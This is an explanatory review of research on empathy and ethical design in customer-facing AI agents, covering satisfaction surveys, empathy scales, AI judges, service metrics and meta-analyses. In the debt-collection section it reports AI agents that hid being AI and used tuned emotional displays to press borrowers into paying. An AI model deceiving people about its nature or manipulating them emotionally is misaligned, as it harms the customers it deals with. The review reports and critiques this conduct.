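# Empathy and ethical design in customer-facing AI agents: effects on users and how they are measured

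## What customer-facing agents do, and what empathy and ethical design mean in them

A customer-facing agent is an AI system that deals directly with a company's customers, by text or voice. It answers questions about orders, bills and accounts, and newer agents can also act for the customer, for example by issuing a refund. Many companies give their agents a warm tone and sympathetic phrases, and many add rules of conduct, such as a requirement to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. Researchers in marketing, psychology and computer science have tested whether these choices change what customers think of the service, what they do next and whether their problems get solved.

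A customer is waiting for a parcel that was due on Tuesday and contains a birthday present for Sunday. On Friday, she writes in the shop's chat window that this is the second time and she is fed up. A neutral reply tells her that the parcel is at the regional depot and will arrive on Saturday. An empathetic reply gives the same facts but opens with "I'm sorry. Waiting three extra days for a birthday present is frustrating, and worse the second time." A third reply keeps the sympathy and adds, "I'm an AI assistant. If you would rather speak to a person, I can connect you."

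The parcel arrives on Saturday in all three cases. The sympathetic opening is *expressed empathy*, the words or voice cues an agent uses to show that it recognises and cares about a user's feelings, regardless of its internal state. *Perceived empathy* is how far the customer feels understood and cared for, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Telling her that she is dealing with an AI is *disclosure*, and moving the conversation to a human employee is *handover*. An *ethical constraint* is a rule that limits how an agent may treat users, such as one that requires disclosure or handover.

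### From scripts to agents that act

Older chatbots follow a script that links keywords or menu choices to fixed answers, so an annoyed customer and a calm one get the same reply. Today's agents run on large language models, which write a new reply each time and can adapt it to the customer's tone. These agents can also call tools, small programs that look up an order or change a record.

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions of such an agent, which handles card deliveries for the Brazilian bank Nubank. The first version could look up where a customer's card was. Later ones could select the right card, avoid sending a duplicate of one recently reissued, and correct the delivery address. The equivalent for the parcel customer would be an agent that finds her parcel and redirects it to her office.

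Developers often test such agents on τ-Bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks with simulated customers. A run passes only if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain all the information the task requires (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026), so expressing sympathy does not in itself improve an agent's score.

Complaints are harder, partly because the agent starts with half the story. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, built 2,500 complaint scenarios from real exchanges on X and had simulated customers reveal their circumstances bit by bit. The agents often offered compensation before they had found out what went wrong, and they did much better when they had the full story at the outset. Paying more did not mean handling the complaint better, either. The most generous model offered 40% more than the top-scoring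 one and still came out behind it on how it treated customers, ran the process and chose a remedy. (An AI judge gave the scores, which the researchers compared with human ratings.)

### Use and satisfaction

Companies have adopted these systems widely. Talkdesk, which sells customer service software, reported that 98% of organisations had AI somewhere in the customer's path, but only 15% had agents that work across departments to resolve a need from end to end, according to Agile Brand Guide's *Companies are deploying AI in customer experience* (2026). The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 service leaders in the spring and found that spending on AI had risen by 38% while overall service budgets had grown by 2%. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia's platform handles more than two million conversations a month, according to Septianto's *Human-like AI not always the answer in customer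 service* (2026). Some tools serve employees as well as shoppers. L'Oréal advisers used to click through about 15 screens to issue a discount code and now type a prompt, according to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026).

Customers have been slower to adopt company chatbots. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026 and found that their use of these chatbots was statistically unchanged since 2022. People were about three times as likely to take a service problem to an outside tool such as ChatGPT. Half of the respondents said service is easier when companies use generative AI, and 87% said the option of reaching a human is essential.

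Users rate AI customer service poorly or well depending on what they are asked. Septianto cites a survey of 1,031 Australians in which 78% had used automated customer service and 39% were satisfied with it. Home of Direct Commerce's *AI cynicism threatens loyalty* reports that 35% of consumers worldwide say AI support solves their problem. In Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025), nearly one in five users saw no benefit from AI customer service, almost four times the rate for AI in general. But in Qualtrics' *The future of customer service* (2026), which asked 7,001 people about their most recent service contact, AI agents averaged 4.41 for friendliness, level with the best of any channel, and 4.08 for understanding the issue.

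These figures probably conflict less than they seem to. A question about automated service in general reminds people of frustrating phone menus, while a question about their latest contact often concerns a routine one that went fine. Most of the surveys also come from firms that sell service software or advice about it. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a poll of 1,001 US adults commissioned by Parloa, which makes AI service agents. Only 13.6% trusted an AI with a complex request, but about 85% said they would probably accept an automated system that resolved their issue nine times in ten. Most of these people seem to object more to service that fails than to automation itself.

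### Recognising a feeling, expressing concern, seeming to care

"Empathy" in this literature covers several things that can occur separately. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. For a service agent, it is more useful to distinguish between detecting a customer's feeling, expressing concern in words, and making the customer feel that someone cares.

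An agent can express concern without detecting how a customer feels. Rohden and Espartel (2026), in *Emotional artificial intelligence*, asked people to imagine tracking a parcel with a chatbot. The neutral version read "Type the number of your parcel", and the empathetic version added "I hope to help you find your package" before it. The added sentence names no feeling and would suit any customer in any mood. Participants gave the empathetic version 4.00 for empathy on a five-point scale, against 2.73 for the neutral one. A high score for perceived empathy is therefore weak evidence that an agent has recognised a customer's feelings.

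Recognizing a customer's emotion accurately does seem to improve their response. Septianto and his colleagues compared a service robot that told customers "I understand you are feeling angry" with one that used the vaguer word "bad". Customers thought the robot was more emotionally competent and were more satisfied when it said "angry".

In blinded comparisons, people judge language models' replies to someone describing a problem as more empathetic than the average human reply, according to the research reviewed in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026). The paper distinguishes an empathic disposition from the language people use to express empathy, and these comparisons concern the language.

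One scenario in *EIBench* (2026), a test of how models manage emotions, has a customer demanding a full refund 35 days after a purchase, though the policy allows refunds only within 14 days. The untrained model repeated the policy at every turn, and the simulated customer ended up more upset than at the start. After training, the model named the customer's feeling, asked what was really wrong and offered a fix that the policy allowed, which the customer accepted. Any one of those changes might have produced the better outcome, so the empathetic wording may not be the cause.

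Customers can also dislike sympathy. Someone who only wants a delivery date may feel *reactance*, the irritation people feel when something seems to intrude on their freedom or personal boundaries.

### The ethical constraints

The constraints that matter here all limit what an agent may do to a customer, even when breaking them would pay:

- Disclosure that the customer is dealing with an AI, which some laws now require.
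- Access to a human, including a handover that does not make the customer start again.
- Refusal of harmful requests, for example from a caller who is trying to get into someone else's account.
- No manipulation. An agent may explain an offer, but it may not use guilt or false urgency to sell it.
- No *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Telling the parcel customer that she is surely owed a refund, when she is not, would be a case of it.
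- Limits on promises, such as a delivery date that the agent cannot guarantee.

An agent can complete a task correctly and still break such rules. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for regulated customer service, scores required disclosures and restrictions on promises separately from whether the agent recorded the customer's details correctly.

### Five levels of outcome

Whether empathy and ethical design work depends on which effects are measured. The evidence falls into five levels, from the customer's first impression to her situation months later.

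| Level | For the parcel customer | Usual record |
|---|---|---|
| Perception of the agent | She finds it kind, or capable, or neither | Questionnaire |
| Satisfaction | She gives the chat four out of five | Rating after the contact |
| Behaviour | She orders again, or leaves | Company logs |
| Resolution | The present arrives before Sunday | Delivery records, no repeat contact |
| Later welfare | Months on, she is better or worse off | Follow-up, which is rare |

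To study how users perceive an agent, researchers mostly ask about *warmth* (whether it means well) and *competence* (whether it is capable), the two main judgements people make of another party. The usual measure of satisfaction is the *satisfaction score* (CSAT), a customer's rating of a service contact. *Resolution* means that the customer's problem is solved.

A good result at one level does not guarantee a good one at the next. In the Qualtrics survey of recent contacts, customers whose issue stayed unresolved rated the agent's understanding 37% lower than other customers did, but its friendliness only 20% lower. People can find an agent pleasant and still leave without an answer. Stated intentions need similar care, because someone who says she would recommend a shop may not go on to do it.

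### When the customer's gain and the company's differ

A *user outcome* is a result that matters to the customer, such as a solved problem, money saved or well-being. A *firm outcome* is a result that matters to the company, such as sales, repayments or lower costs. For the late parcel, the two mostly coincide, but a goodwill payment creates a small conflict because the customer gains what the shop loses.

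The interests of the company and the customer can differ much more in debt collection. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two experiments with a loan collection firm whose AI agents did not disclose that they were AI. The firm's best instructions were to show positive emotion to borrowers who were slightly late and negative emotion to those who were repeatedly late. Under those instructions, the AI agents outperformed human employees in collecting debts by 49% to 94%. This clearly benefits the lender, but the amount collected doesn't show whether borrowers were better off. A borrower who paid sooner may have avoided late fees and a damaged credit record, or may have paid with the rent money.

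Empathy can serve the same purpose. In the trial registered as *Empathy as a persuader*, human debt collectors learn to build an emotional connection with clients because it "could help eventually with repayment". The trial's primary outcome is whether borrowers commit to paying.

Early results can mislead even the lender. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that AI callers were substantially less effective than human ones. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss later payments, even though humans had taken over some of the calls after six days.

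### Reading the numbers

In *random assignment*, chance decides who gets which version, so the groups differ on average only in the version they saw. Rohden and Espartel randomly assigned 108 Portuguese consumers in a *scenario experiment*, in which participants read about or imagine a service contact instead of having a real one. In a *field experiment*, researchers randomly assign real customers to different versions of a service in use.

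The *standardised mean difference* (d or g) is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups. It lets readers compare studies that used different scales. In the parcel study, satisfaction averaged 3.97 with the empathetic wording and 3.44 with the neutral wording. Dividing the difference of 0.53 by the typical spread of about 0.77 gives a d of about 0.69. If one reader of each version were picked at random, the reader of the empathetic version would be more satisfied about 69 times in 100.

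Calculated the same way, the effect is about 1.14 for perceived empathy, 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.42 for the intention to recommend the service, so it is smaller for questions less directly about the wording. When Rohden and Espartel repeated the test with restaurant and hotel bookings, the effect on satisfaction was only about 0.35.

Nubank's engineers test a new version of its agent on simulated customers before releasing it to real ones. Across four versions, Alcobaça and colleagues found a *correlation* (r) of 0.74 between failure scores in simulated and real conversations. A correlation describes how closely two measures move together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. With only four versions, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in four.

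When Nubank switched its card agent to a different language model, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.95 to 9.69). A *95% confidence interval* is a range around an estimate, calculated so that in repeated studies about 95 of 100 such ranges would contain the true value. The bank's recommendation score (the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors) changed by −1.21 points (−3.97 to 1.55). That range includes zero, so the score could have fallen or risen slightly. An earlier change of agent raised the recommendation score by 36.69 points but the share of cases completed without a human by only 4.90 percentage points. Nubank changed far more than tone in both tests, so they provide little evidence about empathy, but a team that tracked only one of the two measures would have misjudged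 both changes.

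## How empathy and customer satisfaction are measured

Studies of empathetic agents usually report separate scores for empathy and satisfaction, and both depend heavily on who gives them. Users, trained raters or language models can score empathy. Users report the empathy they perceived, while raters and models can judge only the empathy expressed in the transcript, and the two kinds of score often differ.

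### Asking the user

Researchers used to adapt questionnaires designed to rate people, often therapists, by replacing the person with "the system". Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)*, doubted that this was valid and built a new scale for machines. They drew 100 candidate statements from interviews with experts, tested 38 of them on 324 people and kept ten. Users rate each statement on a slider from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).

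Six of the statements cover emotional responsiveness, including "The system considered my mental state" and "The system sympathized with me". The other four cover understanding and trust, including "The system understood my goals" and "I trusted the system".

In customer service, an agent could score well on those last four statements by finding a late parcel at once, without a word of sympathy, and the total would count that as empathy. If a study then finds that perceived empathy predicts satisfaction, this may be partly because people like agents that work. Reporting the six emotional statements separately helps, though perhaps not much, because the two groups of statements correlated at 0.84. Some of the six also fit customer service poorly, since few people changing a delivery address need support "in coping with an emotional situation".

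The people who tested the scale heard or watched a scenario and imagined themselves in it, without using any of the systems. The systems in each pair differed greatly. In one pair, a robot blushed and offered encouragement during a board game, while its unempathetic counterpart was an app for logging moves. Across the 38 statements, empathetic systems averaged 67.4 and the others 33.9. The scale may still miss smaller differences, such as those between two chat replies that differ by one sentence.

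In the experiment reported in *Watching AI Think* (2026), chatbots averaged 49 for emotional responsiveness when they showed users emotionally supportive "thinking" and 35 when they showed none. Scores also varied by topic, with conversations about feelings scoring 45 and conversations about habits 37. A company therefore can't fairly use this scale to compare an agent that handles complaints with one that handles address changes.

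Empathy scores are also hard to compare across countries. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a Chinese version with 400 participants from an English-language and a Chinese-language sample. Both groups rated empathetic systems about the same, but Chinese participants rated unempathetic ones substantially higher. Replacing an unempathetic agent with an empathetic one would therefore raise scores less among Chinese customers, and a company could wrongly conclude that they care less about empathy.

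A questionnaire at the end of a conversation also doesn't show what happened during it. In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 information workers rated the AI's replies turn by turn in 695 of their own conversations. A single poor turn substantially lowered the rating of the whole conversation. The workers' explanations also drew on expectations they had never typed, which limits what an outside reader can learn from the text.

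### Trained raters

Trained raters read a conversation and answer set questions about it, such as whether a reply explores the other person's feelings. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) tested how well such ratings agree. They used 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, a pool of crowdworkers and three language models rated the conversations using four sets of questions, 21 in all.

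The researchers measured agreement with *weighted kappa*, which is 1 when two raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Large disagreements count more heavily than small ones. Between pairs of experts, the median kappa was 0.58, but values ranged from 0.11 to 0.84.

Experts agreed most on things they could point to in the text. Agreement (kappa) was 0.77 on whether the supporter gave practical advice and 0.76 on whether the supporter explored the person's experiences and feelings, but only 0.29 on whether a reply communicated an understanding of those feelings. This is a problem because understanding is most of what people mean by empathy. A company that wants reliable scores will be tempted to count questions and stock phrases, which an agent can produce without understanding anything.

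Crowdworkers cost less than experts, but their median agreement with the experts was only 0.33 across the 21 questions (the paper's discussion section gives 0.20). They also gave higher ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as everybody's. One crowdworker agreed with them, but another thought it validated the person's emotions and a third thought it showed understanding.

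For six of the questions, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. The experts' agreement with those ratings was 0.11, and the crowdworkers' was 0.33. The researchers caution that support-seekers and crowdworkers may both rate generously, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. Even so, an expert's score is a poor substitute for asking customers whether they felt understood, though it is better evidence of whether an agent's wording follows good practice.

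### Language models as judges

Companies with millions of chats can't have experts read them all, so many now use a language model to rate them. In the same study, ratings from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts' ratings at a median kappa of 0.60, about as well as the experts agreed with each other. This comparison slightly favors the model, because the study compared its ratings with the median of three experts' ratings, which is steadier than the single ratings used to compare one expert with another.

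Northwestern University's announcement of the paper's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), describes the models as almost as good as experts and much better than lay people. That is fair on average, but the model did worst at judging whether a supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions, which matters a great deal to a service team. Its agreement with the experts on this question was 0.17, while the experts' median agreement with each other was 0.49. A company that relied on such a model could miss many of the replies it most needs to catch. The conversations also concerned personal troubles, and nobody has shown that the same figures hold for customer service conversations about bills and parcels. Newer models may well do better on both counts.

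Measures of agreement between AI judges and human raters can also conflict. *ES-MemEval* (2026) tests AI agents that give emotional support over long periods. In a check on a small sample of dialogues, it reports a kappa between the AI judge and human raters of 0.57 for one system and 0.19 for another. But the judge and the humans gave identical scores to 70% of the first system's dialogues and 86.7% of the second's.

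This happened because the humans had rated nearly everything highly. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each call 90% of replies good, choosing them at random, both will say "good" 81% of the time and both will say "bad" 1% of the time, so they will agree on 82% of replies by chance. An observed agreement of 86.7% then gives a kappa of (86.7 − 82) / (100 − 82), or about 0.26. This will often happen with polished service agents, and a judge can then match people on most replies and still be nearly useless for finding the bad ones.

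Checking an AI judge against human ratings before using it should be routine. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) compared five candidate judges with human ratings of empathy and chose the one that agreed best. The choice of human raters matters, though. When Suh and colleagues had a language model predict the ratings that users had given their own conversations, it picked the right level out of five 49% of the time, and its ranking correlated with the users' at only 0.37. For now, AI judges seem to match expert readers' ratings much better than customers' own.

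### Measures of the service itself

Companies have more ways of recording how a service contact went, and each of them can look good when the contact was bad.

| Measure | What it records | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction score (CSAT) | The customer's rating of the contact, usually just after it ends | She answers before she knows whether the promised fix will happen |
| Likelihood to recommend | Her answer, usually from 0 to 10, about the company | Prices and products may sway it more than one chat does |
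| Resolution | Whether the problem went away, according to company records or a label on the chat | A company may label a chat "resolved" because it ended |
| Repeat contact | Whether she came back with the same problem within a set period | Customers who give up count as successes |
| Escalation | Whether she asked for, or got, a human or a supervisor | Hiding the option improves the figure |
| Sentiment | The emotional tone of the words, usually scored by a model | Polite customers sound happier than they are |

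Suppose the shop's agent apologises warmly to the parcel customer on Friday and promises delivery on Saturday. She thanks it and gives it five stars. The parcel doesn't come, and she phones the following Wednesday. Only the delivery record shows that the birthday present was late, because her rating was perfect, the chat's sentiment was positive, she never asked for a human, and she didn't contact the shop again within three days.

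An agent can also score badly when it gets a customer the help she needs. Suppose a curt agent immediately puts her through to an employee, who finds the parcel and sends it by courier, so the present arrives on time. The agent may still get two stars and an escalation on its record.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a divergence of this kind in a large experiment at Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, the company randomly gave about half of 5,940 recently hired service employees an AI assistant. The assistant drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat, and employees could send the draft, edit it or ignore it. The experiment did not test empathy, since customers were still talking to a human and the assistant's job was to diagnose problems. It is useful here because the researchers had both ratings and repeat contacts for the same operation.

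Access to the assistant raised the average rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval roughly 0.01 to 0.08). The share of customers who returned with the same issue within three days changed by 0.0 percentage points (roughly −0.4 to 0.4), although it was high enough, at 38% of all chats, to have plenty of room to fall. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant helped employees diagnose and explain problems faster but gave them no new authority to fix them.

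The gap was much wider among employees whose earlier ratings were in the bottom fifth. The assistant raised their ratings by 0.81 points, but repeat contact still did not change. A manager who saw only the ratings would probably have thought these employees were now solving many more problems. Among the best-rated fifth, the two measures agreed, as ratings fell by 0.28 points and repeat contact rose by 0.9 percentage points.

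Repeat contact is also an imperfect measure of resolution. Some of the 38% may have come back only to ask about a refund already on its way, and some customers with an unresolved problem will have given up instead of coming back. These errors matter less when comparing two randomly assigned groups, as long as they occur equally often in both.

### Who answers the survey

Customers rated 388,793 of the 2,564,606 chats in the Alibaba experiment, or about 15%. If 70% of the people who answer a survey with that response rate are satisfied, the share among all customers could be anywhere from 10.5% (if everyone else is dissatisfied) to 95.5% (if everyone else is satisfied). Both extremes are unlikely, but the survey alone can't rule them out.

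A low response rate does less damage to a comparison between two versions of an agent, provided that the same kinds of customers answer in both. The real danger is that empathy changes who answers. A customer who has just had a kind reply may feel that she owes the agent a rating. Take 1,000 customers for each version, of whom 700 are satisfied in both cases:

| | Neutral agent | Empathetic agent |
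|---|---|---|
| Satisfied customers who answer | 105 of 700 (15%) | 140 of 700 (20%) |
| Dissatisfied customers who answer | 45 of 300 (15%) | 45 of 300 (15%) |
| Measured satisfaction | 105 / 150 = 70% | 140 / 185 = 76% |

Measured satisfaction rises by almost six percentage points, although no customer is happier. Sympathy could also have the same effect by calming dissatisfied customers just enough that they don't bother to complain. If their response rate fell from 15% to 10% and satisfied customers responded at the same rate as before, measured satisfaction would be 78%.

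The first check is to compare the two versions' overall response rates. In the table, 15% of customers respond after the neutral agent and 18.5% after the empathetic one. Ni and colleagues ran this check and found that the assistant changed the chance of a rating by only 0.01 percentage points (roughly −0.2 to 0.2), which rules out a gap like the 3.5-point one in the table.

A steady overall response rate doesn't rule out small shifts in who responds. The assistant reduced the share of dissatisfied ratings by 1.2 percentage points, from about 35%. If the response rate of dissatisfied customers fell from 15.0% to 14.5% while everyone else's rose from 15.0% to 15.3%, the overall rate would stay at about 15%. The share of dissatisfied ratings would still fall by 1.2 points, with no change in how anyone felt. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, but slight changes in who responds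 could produce average effects this small. It would take a far larger change to explain the 0.81-point increase among the lowest-rated employees.

Most figures on which customers don't answer surveys come from companies that sell an alternative to surveys. Cisco, whose software predicts satisfaction from calls, says replies tend to come from customers with exceptionally good or bad experiences. Level AI sells software that analyses service conversations, and the survey instalment of its *The Conversation Lab* covers 9.4 million conversations from the first half of 2026. Only 4.2% of them produced a survey response. The response rate was 5.0% when the customer's problem was resolved and 3.2% when it wasn't, as judged by Level AI's software. The company also notes that employees judged on their scores have a reason to steer happy customers towards the survey.

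### Satisfaction inferred from the transcript

Vendors use a model to score every conversation, so the scores also cover customers who don't answer surveys. Level AI calls its version inferred customer satisfaction, or iCSAT. According to Level AI's *What is Inferred Customer Satisfaction (iCSAT)?*, the model assesses the customer's emotional tone, how much effort the customer had to make (repeating themselves, waiting, being transferred) and whether the issue was resolved. It infers all three from the conversation and combines them into a score from 1 to 5.

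In the 9.4 million conversations, survey scores averaged 4.36 and iCSAT averaged 3.73. Level AI concludes that surveys overstate satisfaction by 0.63 points. In its published breakdown, the customers who answered the survey had an average iCSAT of about 3.95, so roughly 0.22 of the gap comes from who answers. The other 0.41 arises because these customers rated their conversations higher than the model did.

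Level AI treats the model as right in those cases, which is odd for a measure of customer satisfaction. The disagreement was greatest for unresolved problems, where the model's average was 1.95 and the customers' was 3.52. Resolution is one of the inputs to iCSAT, so an unresolved contact is almost bound to score low. The company acknowledges that a customer may still be content with a clear explanation or a scheduled follow-up. Across all the surveyed conversations, the two scores correlated at 0.39 and differed by 1.07 points on average. iCSAT seems more accurately described as an index of how well the contact went than as a prediction of what the customer would say.

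The empathy instalment of Level AI's *The Conversation Lab* (2026) may be the largest published analysis of empathy in customer service, covering 35.1 million conversations at 85 companies. Agents explicitly acknowledged the customer's emotion in only 18.2% of conversations. Those conversations had an average iCSAT of 3.94, against 3.52 for the rest. CX Dive, a trade publication, reported the result as evidence that customers are more satisfied when a representative expresses empathy.

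The agents seem to have been mostly human, since CX Dive calls them representatives and Level AI advises companies to coach them. The analysis does not report results for AI agents separately, so it offers little evidence on how customers respond to sympathy from them.

Level AI's software scored both empathy and satisfaction, and no customer rated either. For empathy, the software scored conversations on questions containing the word "empathy" or "sympathy", and any score above zero counted as an acknowledgement. Its iCSAT models then scored satisfaction from the same conversations. The analysis therefore shows only that conversations the software marks as empathetic also get higher satisfaction scores from the same software.

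Deriving both scores from the same text is a serious weakness. If a friendly conversation leads a model to give higher ratings on every question, the two scores will rise together even when the customer feels nothing. Averaging over 35 million conversations removes random errors, but it does not reduce an error that both scores share.

ServiceNow's *Inferred CSAT & Factors LLM* describes a product that links empathy and satisfaction even more closely, because a single model produces both scores from one reading of the transcript. ServiceNow staff labelled the training examples according to set rubrics, so the model learned what the staff thought a satisfied customer looks like. The company also warns that if a customer's survey answer remains in the transcript, the model is likely to copy it.

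Whether the customer's problem was resolved could explain the Level AI result without any such bias. An employee who is able to fix a problem may also have more time and patience for sympathy. In the survey data, resolved conversations had an average iCSAT of 4.74 and unresolved ones 1.95, a difference of 2.79 points. If the empathetic conversations were 15 percentage points more likely to end in a resolution, that alone would account for the full 0.42.

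The differences between industries fit this explanation. Acknowledging emotion was associated with a 14.8% higher iCSAT in technology and 14.3% in financial services, but only 2.7% in utilities and 1.8% in healthcare. Rob Dwyer of Level AI told CX Dive that the gain depends on how emotional the customer is and how much the agent can do about the outcome, meaning that sympathy works best when the agent can offer a fix. The same pattern would appear if the fix accounted for most of the higher satisfaction and the sympathy merely accompanied it.

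Some of the bias probably also understates the benefit of sympathy, because agents mostly acknowledge frustration when a customer is frustrated, and frustrated customers start from a lower score. With biases in both directions, the real benefit could be larger than 0.42 points, or there could be none. Level AI could narrow this down using the roughly 410,000 conversations in its survey cohort that customers rated themselves. It could compare those ratings with empathy scores based only on what the agent wrote, separately for resolved and unresolved problems.

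## What the pooled experiments show about ratings and behaviour

Results vary widely between individual experiments on agents. For example, Rohden and Espartel's added sentence raised satisfaction about twice as much for a parcel as for restaurant and hotel bookings. A *meta-analysis* combines many such studies to estimate the average effect and find out what makes it larger or smaller.

Researchers first convert every result to a common scale, often *Hedges' g*, the standardised mean difference corrected for small samples. They then average the results, giving more weight to more precise studies. Suppose the effect is 0.70 in a study of 100 people and 0.20 in a study of 400. If both studies estimate the same true effect, the larger one gets four times the weight and the average is 0.30.

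Studies of agents rarely estimate the same effect, because their bots, tasks and customers differ. A *random-effects* model assumes each study has its own true effect and estimates their average. It adds the variation between studies to each study's sampling error, which makes the studies' weights more equal. If the true effects in the example had a variance of 0.05, the average would be 0.40. Many studies also report several outcomes from the same people, so some meta-analyses add a level to the model to avoid counting those outcomes as separate studies.

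### Human-like chatbots and plain ones

Klein (2025), in *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, pooled experiments that made text chatbots more human-like. The analysis covers 800 effects from 142 papers, some unpublished, with 41,642 participants. On average, the cues improved users' responses by g = 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.44).

If one user of each version were picked at random, the user of the human-like bot would respond more favourably about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. This assumes bell-shaped scores with the same spread in both groups. Given the spread of ratings in the parcel study, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations would equal about 0.28 points on a five-point satisfaction scale, a gain that most companies would welcome but few customers would notice.

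The average covers attitudes, perceptions, feelings, rapport, trust and behaviour, and Klein found that the benefit varied with the outcome and the conditions. It therefore can't be used to forecast sales. Human-like cues also include many features other than empathy, such as a name or a face. An earlier pooled analysis, *A meta-analysis of the effect of chatbot anthropomorphism on the customer journey* (2023), found that human-like chatbots improved customers' positive responses but did not reduce their negative attitudes. The effect depended partly on the result of the service.

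### Empathy and related skills in health agents

Health research comes closer to testing empathy. *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025) pooled 25 experiments with 4,525 participants. Each experiment compared two versions of an agent, one of which had less of a conversational skill such as empathetic replies, small talk, humour or referring back to what the user had said. Empathetic replies were the most common of these skills, appearing in 18 of the 31 studies in the wider review.

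| Outcome | Average effect, g (95% confidence interval) | Chance that a random user of the more skilled agent has the better result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of the agent | 0.45 (0.24 to 0.66) | 62% |
| Psychological outcomes | 0.49 (0.19 to 0.78) | 64% |
| Use of the agent | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) | 53% |
| Health outcomes | 0.18 (−0.13 to 0.50) | 55% |

Users liked the more skilled agents better and felt better after talking to them, based on psychological measures that included mood, stress and feeling supported. The effects on use and health were not *statistically significant*, meaning that their confidence intervals included zero.

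The health result depends too heavily on individual studies to support a conclusion either way. All 21 effects come from three studies. Removing one raises the average to 0.44, and removing another lowers it to 0.00. One of those two tested personalised persuasive messages, and the other tested small talk and an agent that talked about its own feelings. Neither tested empathetic replies, so the average is very weak evidence about whether empathy improves health.

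The effect on evaluations is more robust, staying between 0.39 and 0.48 when any single study is removed. It also includes the effects of skills other than empathy, because several experiments changed more than one skill at once. The typical study concerned mental health rather than customer service. The average effect on evaluations was 0.59 in mental health conversations and about 0.34 where the agent gave medical information or advice, which is closer to customer service, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

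The quality of the studies is a bigger worry, because pooling cannot correct a bias that many of them share. Qin and colleagues rated 11 of the 25 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 as raising some concerns, and one as having a low risk.

### Chatbots and human employees

*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) pooled 943 effects from 327 studies that compared human employees with robots, chatbots or algorithms. The studies did not vary the agent's empathy, but the analysis is useful here because it separates customers' opinions of the agent, their opinions of the company and their behaviour.

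The results are correlations, and a negative one means that customers responded better to the human. The overall correlation for chatbots was −0.122, equivalent to a standardised mean difference of about −0.25. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen customer served by a chatbot would respond more favourably than a randomly chosen one served by a human about 43% of the time.

| Response to chatbots compared with humans | Number of effects | Correlation (r) | Statistically significant |
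|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived warmth | 18 | −0.054 | No |
| Perceived competence | 27 | −0.132 | Yes |
| Appraisal of the agent, such as trust in it | 38 | −0.237 | Yes |
| Appraisal of the company, such as satisfaction | 93 | −0.060 | Yes |
| Intentions towards the company | 60 | −0.087 | Yes |
| Behaviour towards the company, such as buying | 7 | −0.059 | No |

The data on chatbots are too imprecise to support Gelbrich and colleagues' conclusion that customers choose and buy from automated agents as if they were dealing with humans. With only seven effects, the 95% confidence interval for behaviour runs from about −0.33 to 0.21, so companies using chatbots could be losing a lot of business or gaining a fair amount. Pooling all three kinds of agent gives an average effect of −0.014 and a narrower interval of about −0.12 to 0.09, but 17 of those 24 effects concern robots and algorithms.

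In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026) pooled 146 studies in which the agent and the human performed equally well. A confidence interval that includes zero can mean either that there is no effect or that there are too few data to detect one, so they used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no difference" and "some difference". There was strong evidence that people trusted agents as much as humans in practice, for example by relying on them under uncertainty (g = −0.020), and substantial evidence that they were equally satisfied with the interaction (g = 0.085). However, people found agents less likeable (g = −0.352) and, despite the equal performance, less competent (g = −0.457).

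On average, people were equally satisfied with agents and humans, but the results differed between studies. About 95% of the variation in the satisfaction results reflected real differences between effects rather than sampling error. For instance, people were more satisfied with an agent than with a human when the two sides had opposing goals, but not when they were cooperating. A refund dispute may be closer to the case of opposing goals.

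### What narrows the gap

Gelbrich and colleagues also used *meta-regression*, which predicts the size of an effect from the features of each study. Chatbots with a name were almost level with humans, with a predicted correlation of −0.010. A human-like look worsened results overall. Chatbots with little resemblance to a person were also almost level with humans (−0.005), while those with a moderate resemblance, such as cartoon avatars, did worst. The effect of human-like design therefore depends on which cues a company uses and how human-like they are, and some cues probably do harm despite Klein's positive average.

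The model predicts a clear advantage for chatbots (0.281) in embarrassing situations, such as buying an antifungal treatment, perhaps because customers don't expect a machine to judge them. Chatbots also did relatively well when the customer got a bad result (0.074). The researchers suggest that people take a refusal less personally from a machine, which they expect to follow standard procedures.

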